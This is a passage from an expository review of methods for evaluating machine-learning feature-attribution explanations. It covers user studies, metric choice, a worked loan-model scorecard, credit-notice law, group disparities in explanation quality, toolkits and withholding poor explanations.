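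Neither test checked what people had understood. Rossberg and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future work measure comprehension objectively. Self-reports can mislead because someone may feel that "weight" is clear without knowing how the model uses it. By contrast, "Hearing (right)" scored comparatively low despite its everyday words, and the researchers suspect that people did not understand its units.

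The accuracies were nearly equal, so choosing understandable features lowered accuracy little, but limiting the model to five features may have lowered it more. With all 24 features, models of the smoking data had an average balanced accuracy of 83%, compared with about 75.5% for either five-feature model. The settings differed, so the comparison is only approximate. There was no such loss on the telecoms data. Rossberg and colleagues chose five features to limit the reader's mental effort, but did not test whether six or ten would have been harder to follow.

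Their method also works only for someone who can train a new model. If an existing model relies on serum creatinine, a post-hoc explanation that mentions weight instead is easier to read but wrong. The explanation can still describe creatinine in plain words, and the scale could help identify which features need such a description.

### Arithmetic and format

A feature count also doesn't measure how much arithmetic the reader must do for each feature. For the applicant with a salary proof of 0.90, a table of weights and an integrated-gradients attribution both use one line for that feature. A reader of the table must multiply the weight, 0.60, by 0.90 to get 0.54, which the attribution gives directly.

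Slack and colleagues found that people took longer when a model required more operations, but the models were also of different types. We can reasonably assume that doing the multiplication in advance helps, but a proper test would vary the arithmetic while keeping the model and features the same.

The texts in Rossberg and colleagues' study contain no arithmetic. They list the features in order of importance, indicate whether a number is above or below average, and separate the features that supported the prediction from those that counted against it. This makes the explanation easier to read, but the reader can't tell whether the first feature mattered slightly more than the second or ten times as much.

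The same information can also appear as a chart, a set of rules or a paragraph. *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025) compared these formats in an online study with 213 people. Participants adjusted the settings of a virtual egg-cooking machine to soft-boil an egg, with up to five attempts at each of six tasks. An optimisation program recommended values for six settings, and participants could change four or five of them. The explanations showed which settings were worth adjusting.

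All three explanation formats made people more successful, reduced the number of attempts they needed, and improved their comprehension and confidence, without noticeably increasing their workload. The formats had similar effects.

The paper's title goes further than this result. Finding no clear difference between the formats does not prove that they are equally good, and the task mostly involved following advice about which settings to change. Format may matter more when the reader has to follow a chain of conditions, such as working out whether either of two documents would have been enough.

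The best format for an explanation probably depends on the task. Narayanan and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Huysmans and colleagues, in which people working on credit scoring preferred decision tables and were more accurate with them. But in a 1992 study of games, people preferred decision trees to tables. Narayanan and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Lakkaraju and colleagues, in which people could describe a model's decision boundaries faster and more accurately from a set of independent rules than from an ordered list.

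An explanation in a more appealing format can be less faithful. Chakraborty and colleagues cite research in which turning heatmap explanations into words made them seem more helpful but reduced their fidelity.

### The reader's expertise

Readers with different backgrounds may want different amounts of detail. *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations on ten machine-learning experts and ten novices. Participants used DashAI, a no-code program for building models, to produce a Kernel SHAP explanation of one prediction and two kinds of chart about the model as a whole.

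The novices were more satisfied with the explanations than the experts, who were more critical of the level of detail and completeness. The difference in overall satisfaction was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.082), and the groups were too small to give a reliable estimate of its size. Satisfaction also did not differ significantly between participants who examined the explanations one at a time and those who saw them together (p = 0.38), but with ten people in each group, only a large effect was likely to show up.

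The experts' complaints resemble those of Kononenko's doctors, who also wanted more than a short rule. But DashAI's testers were experts in machine learning, not medicine, and the two kinds of knowledge help with different parts of an explanation. A doctor knows what a high creatinine level means but may misread its Shapley value as the effect of changing that level, while an engineer may understand the Shapley value but not the blood test.

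Both studies recorded what experts wanted, but neither showed that longer explanations helped them understand the model better. Rossberg and colleagues recommend having the people who will receive an explanation rate its features. They recruited members of the public for their own studies, so the scores may not apply to doctors, who would probably find serum creatinine easier to understand.

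## Carrying out an evaluation and reporting it

On the loan model, the evaluator's choices can determine whether explanation A or B scores better. B does better on comprehensiveness if each explanation names one feature, and A does better if each names two. On the prediction gap, B does better under mild noise and A under strong noise. An evaluator who makes these choices after seeing the scores can justify whichever explanation they already preferred. In a sound evaluation, the evaluator therefore makes the choices before seeing the scores, then checks how much the result depends on them.

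### The steps in order

1. Write down who will use the explanation, what they will use it for and what claim they will take from it. An applicant might read a list of two features as "these earned most of my score" or as "losing either of these would lower my score". A's top two features fit the first reading and B's fit the second.

2. Choose metrics that test that claim. Comprehensiveness suits the first reading if the list has room for every substitute, and infidelity with one feature removed at a time suits the second. B gets a perfect score on that version of infidelity by construction, so the case for B has to rest on the claim. Add a consistency test if the explainer draws random samples, and a stability test if people will compare similar cases.

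3. Fix the baseline value, the noise, the number of features k, any thresholds and the rule for declaring a winner. Save them with a date before computing any scores. If two baselines are equally realistic, commit to reporting both.

4. Score a random explanation on the same inputs, and run the explainer on a model simple enough to show the correct answer. An explainer that fails on a formula with four features is not ready for a neural network.

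5. Compute the scores on many inputs and report intervals. When two explanations cover the same inputs, the useful interval is the one for the difference between them. Suppose A beats B by 0.03 on average over 200 applicants, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.20. The 95% interval then runs from about 0.002 to 0.058, so A probably is better, but by an uncertain amount.

6. Repeat the comparison within groups, such as men and women or approved and refused applicants, because a good average can hide poor explanations for some of them.

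7. Test the explanation on the people who will use it, doing their real task, and include cases where the model is wrong. One group should see no explanation. Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% correct answers with 80% power takes about 350 people per group if each person answers one question. The cost helps explain why, as Sarpong and Commey note, tests with domain experts on real applications remain rare, although they are often the most relevant to decisions.

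8. Publish the settings, the code and all the scores, including those on which the preferred explanation lost.

### A scorecard for the two loan explanations

The table gives the main results for A and B. The random column averages the results over all 24 orders of the features or, for lists of two, over all six pairs. The stability row uses the graded version of the model, in which the savings proof rises from 0.89 to 0.91.

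| Measure | Better when | A | B | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, one feature removed | Lower | 0.045 | 0 | – |
| Comprehensiveness, two features | Higher | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| Sufficiency, two features | Lower | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.225 |
| Deletion | Lower | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Insertion | Higher | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Error in the proofs' combined credit | Lower | 0 | 0.60 | – |
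| Change near the switch, as a share of the total | Lower | 0.015 | 0.047 | – |
| Distance between repeated runs | Lower | 0 | 0 | – |
| Non-zero features | Lower | 4 | 2 | – |

Some of these scores look weaker next to the random column. B's comprehensiveness of 0.25 is hardly better than a random pair's. A's sufficiency is slightly worse than random, because its second proof adds nothing to the first, while most random pairs combine a proof with something else. An evaluator who used only sufficiency would have had to report that neither explanation beat chance.

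A is clearly better for an applicant who wants to know what earned the score, because the rows on comprehensiveness and combined credit matter most for that purpose. B is better for an applicant who wants to know which single item they must not lose. B is also shorter, but only because it leaves out the proofs.

A combined score would hide this choice. Suppose the evaluator averages comprehensiveness with the Gini index, which is 0.25 for A and 0.65 for B. B then scores higher, 0.450 to 0.425. If the evaluator first divides comprehensiveness by 0.85, the difference from the baseline, A scores higher, 0.478 to 0.472. Both versions weight the two measures equally and look reasonable. A reader who saw only the totals would conclude that the explanations were about equally good, although they are suited to different questions.

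### What the law decides about a credit refusal

The law sometimes partly settles the first three steps. American lenders must send rejected applicants an adverse action notice that states the principal reasons for the decision. This duty dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and also covers some unfavourable changes to existing credit. Shanklin and colleagues examine how far the law and its purposes can determine what a fidelity metric should measure.

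The law clearly requires fidelity to the model. The official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the duty, says that reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". A reason that only sounds sensible to the applicant or a human reviewer does not meet that standard. The lender also must not leave out a principal reason, so a suitable metric has to penalise omissions as well as false reasons.

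One aim of the notices is to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions. That works only if an innocent-looking reason cannot replace the real one. A useful test with a known answer would therefore be to build a model that openly uses a protected characteristic and check whether the notice lists it.

The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice therefore does not state how much each factor counted, and the sizes of the attributions matter only because they determine which factors are listed. Metrics that test which features were selected are thus more suitable here than metrics that test the size of each attribution.

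The official interpretation requires no single method for choosing the reference applicant. One of its two examples compares the applicant with the average of people at or slightly above the passing score, and the other with the average of all applicants. The first example supports the near-threshold reference that Shanklin and colleagues prefer, but the second shows that the law does not require it. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their procedure with a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every predictor. An applicant compared with such a strong customer might be told about shortfalls they did not have to fix to be approved.

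A reference near the threshold is not enough by itself, as the loan model shows. An applicant with a clean record and a long-held account but neither proof scores 0.35 and is refused, because the threshold is 0.50. The lowest score above the threshold is 0.70, for someone with one proof and nothing else. If the reference has a salary proof, the Shapley values attribute the refusal only to the missing salary proof, and if it has a savings proof, only to the missing savings proof. A reference with all four features scores 0.95, much further from the threshold, but it leads to a notice that lists both documents.

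The Wells Fargo procedure would solve this problem by grouping related features into factors that a lender can communicate and computing Shapley values for those factors. Grouping the two documents as "proof of means" produces the same reason for all three references. That reason is also accurate, because the formula scores only the larger of the two proofs.

The law does not specify how to rank factors that act together, such as the short credit history and high credit use in the earlier example. Shanklin and colleagues show that the Wells Fargo selection procedure is equivalent to choosing the notice with the highest score on a particular correlation metric. An evaluator who tested the procedure with that metric would find every notice perfect, even if the procedure handled joint penalties wrongly.

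A lender can at least measure how much the open question matters by producing every notice twice, once with Shapley values and once by replacing one factor at a time, and counting how many refused applicants would get different reasons. For the refused applicant above, both methods give the two proofs as the reasons when the four-feature reference is used. If the methods often disagree, the lender needs to justify its choice between them on grounds other than a fidelity score.

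The notice requirement seems secure, although the guidance around it has changed. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that the requirement applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms, but it withdrew that guidance in 2025. According to Shanklin and colleagues, neither the withdrawal nor a 2026 rule that narrowed other parts of Regulation B affected the requirement.

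### Differences between groups

Dai and colleagues were the first to test several quality metrics for differences between groups. They compared men and women in the German Credit and Student Performance datasets, and racial groups in COMPAS. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression and a neural network with three hidden layers, and explained both with LIME, SHAP, MAPLE (another method based on local approximations), plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients.

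They set k to 5 for both fidelity metrics and averaged the prediction gap over 1,000 noisy copies of each input. They repeated the procedure on five random splits of the data, each with 80% for training and 20% for testing, and calculated each group's average score on every split. They then used a Mann-Whitney test, which depends only on the order of the values, to compare one group's five averages with the other's.

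| Metric | Tests | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth fidelity (logistic regression only) | 18 | 2 |
| Prediction gap | 36 | 11 |
| Stability | 36 | 5 |
| Consistency | 36 | 1 |
| Sparsity | 36 | 11 |
| Total | 162 | 30 (18.5%) |

(The sparsity results include 12 p-values below 0.05, one more than the researchers counted.)

Integrated gradients had the largest number of significant differences, with nine in 27 tests, followed by SHAP with eight, while MAPLE had one. At least one metric showed a difference in 20 of the 36 combinations of dataset, model and method, and in half of those 20 only one metric did. An evaluator who checks a single metric could therefore easily miss a difference in another.

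About five of the 162 tests would be significant by chance at the 5% level. This is fewer than the eight that 5% of 162 would give, because with so few values the test gives a false positive only about 3.2% of the time. Thirty were significant, so some of the differences are probably real, but the study cannot show which ones. The researchers report no correction for multiple tests, and none of their results could have passed the simplest one, which divides 5% by the number of tests. That gives a threshold of 0.0003, and the smallest p-value possible when comparing five averages with five others is 0.008. With eight splits instead of five, a result could have passed.

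The splits also reuse the same people, so the five averages are not independent. A significant result shows that a difference recurs within one dataset, but not that it is large or would recur with new applicants.

Dai and colleagues argue that unequal fidelity or consistency always indicates a problem with the explanation method, while unequal stability or sparsity may come from the model. This seems too strong for the prediction gap. In a logistic regression, the same small change to the inputs moves a probability of 0.5 nearly three times as far as a probability of 0.9. If one group has more borderline cases, its prediction gap will be larger even if its explanations are just as good. Subtracting a random explanation's score within each group would help separate this effect from a difference in explanation quality.

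Dhaini and colleagues extended the question to language models in their 2025 study of gender differences. They tested six attribution methods on five models, including BERT and GPT-2, with seven metrics of fidelity, stability and sparsity. They used four datasets. In two, the model had to identify the gender in a sentence, in the third it had to decide whether a sentence expressed a stereotype, and the fourth was a text version of COMPAS. They also trained two of the models from scratch on the gender tasks.

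Of 5,040 tests, 3,647 (72.4%) were significant, against about 250 expected by chance. Each test compared scores for individual sentences instead of five averages, so it could detect much smaller differences than the earlier study could. A more informative count includes only significant tests with a difference of at least 0.2 standard deviations, the conventional mark of a small effect. There were 2,761 of these (54.8% of all tests).

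Differences were most common on tasks where gender was the label. Stability differed by at least that much in 85% of runs on the gender tasks, but in 45% on COMPAS and 42% on stereotypes. The fidelity metrics that partly mask words instead of deleting them showed significant differences in more than 95% of runs on the gender tasks, but in fewer than 40% on COMPAS and 20% on stereotypes.

Dhaini and colleagues conclude that the explanation methods contribute to the gender disparity, because it persisted in models trained from scratch on balanced data. But a model trained on balanced data can still treat the genders differently. For example, a classifier could learn to answer "female" when it finds a word like "she" and "male" otherwise. Deleting "she" would then change the answer, while deleting "he" would not, so comprehensiveness would differ between the groups even with perfect explanations.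 The study gives this reading some support, since the fidelity differences for a given model often favoured the same gender whichever explanation method the researchers used. They infer that the model influences which gender is favoured more than the method does.

A difference between groups is therefore a reason to investigate. Running the explainer on a formula that treats both groups identically is one way to check whether the method causes the difference.

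### Toolkits and what they leave to the user

Pereira and colleagues compared five of the software packages that compute these metrics. Their count of the metrics in Quantus comes from a 2023 description, so the number may have grown since. The last column of the table covers overlap with a marked region, tests of axioms and tests that randomize the model.

| Toolkit | Fidelity | Stability | Sparsity | Other |
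|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantus | 9 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| LEAF | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AIX360 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Captum | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| TorchRay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Quantus has the widest range and accepts any explanation given as a list of attributions. LEAF handles only LIME and SHAP. Captum and TorchRay mainly produce explanations, and Dai and colleagues used Captum for three of their six methods. The OpenXAI toolkit includes both versions of the prediction gap that Shanklin and colleagues describe, one for the top-ranked features and one for the rest.

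A metric that is easy to run in a toolkit may still be unsuitable for the data. Researchers designed many of these metrics for images, and a measure of overlap with a marked region means little for a loan form. Pereira and colleagues had to reshape each row of a table into the format of an image before they could run one of the deletion tests in Quantus. Simple checks, or a test run on a small formula like the loan score, can catch errors such as the impossible maximum sensitivities they reported before anyone interprets the results.

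### A checklist for the report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attribution. They present it as a suggestion to authors and reviewers, not an agreed standard. Here is the checklist applied to explanation A.

| Item | Entry for explanation A |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Loan formula; score for one applicant |
| Features and display | Four yes-or-no features; signed values |
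| Baseline | 0 on every feature, which scores 0.10 |
| Meaning of "removed" | Set to the baseline value |
| Orders or samples | All 24 orders |
| Axioms satisfied | Values add up to 0.85; interchangeable features get equal credit |
| Approximation and random variation | None |
| Sanity check | Setting the weight on the proofs to 0 reduces their values to 0 |
| Fidelity and stability | Comprehensiveness 0.60 with two features; change of 0.015 near the switch |
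| Known weaknesses | Does not show that one proof can replace the other |

The table takes a minute to read and contains nearly everything someone else would need to reproduce A. The last entry may be the most valuable, since it is a warning about the mistake readers are most likely to make.

The checklist does more to make an attribution reproducible than to show whether it is good. It does not cover who will use the explanation, how a random explanation scored, whether quality differed between groups or whether anyone tested it on people. For example, Sarpong and Commey's sample entry for a credit-risk model reports an infidelity of 0.012 for a predicted probability of default. The square root is about 0.11, so the attributions typically mispredicted the change in probability by about 11 percentage points. That could be good or poor, depending on how far the probability moved, and a random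 control would help to settle which. The entry also omits a stability score, although stability is on the checklist.

### Withholding a poor explanation

An evaluation usually ends with a choice of method, but even the best method will explain some cases badly. Stradiotti and colleagues propose that in such cases a system should withhold both the explanation and the prediction, and pass the case to a person. Their method, REX, trains a second model to estimate the quality of each explanation. This model takes the attributions, a fidelity score and a consistency score as inputs, and learns from explanations that people have labelled good or poor. The user sets the quality threshold for withholding, for instance to match the number of cases staff have time to review.

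The researchers first tested REX on five datasets with simulated judgments. They measured the probability that it would rate a good explanation above a poor one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. REX scored between 0.67 and 0.99 and beat every alternative on every dataset. It had an advantage because an explanation counted as poor if it was in the bottom 10% for fidelity or consistency, and REX had access to both scores.

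The test on people is more informative. The researchers trained a model to predict whether a football shot would result in a goal, and explained its predictions for 1,050 shots with Kernel SHAP. They recruited 175 participants who knew football, kept the answers of 149, and discarded explanations on which the raters disagreed too much. REX scored 0.64 at finding bad explanations, and the next best method scored 0.53. The model's confidence in its predictions, which many systems use to decide when to ask for human help, scored 0.46. So a confident prediction did not indicate a good explanation, but REX was only moderately good at finding the bad ones.

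Those ratings also measured whether people agreed with an explanation, not whether it described the model, so a low rating can point to a bad model, as it would have for the newsgroup classifier. Withholding a prediction whose explanation is rated low protects the person who would have relied on it. But the system should keep a record of the withheld explanations so that developers can see the evidence that the model needs fixing.

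A lender that withholds an explanation still has a duty to give reasons, so whoever takes over a refused application must be able to state the real ones. Also, if explanations are worse for one group, that group's applications will go to manual review more often and may take longer. The lender should therefore compare the share of withheld explanations between groups, as it would any other measure of quality.
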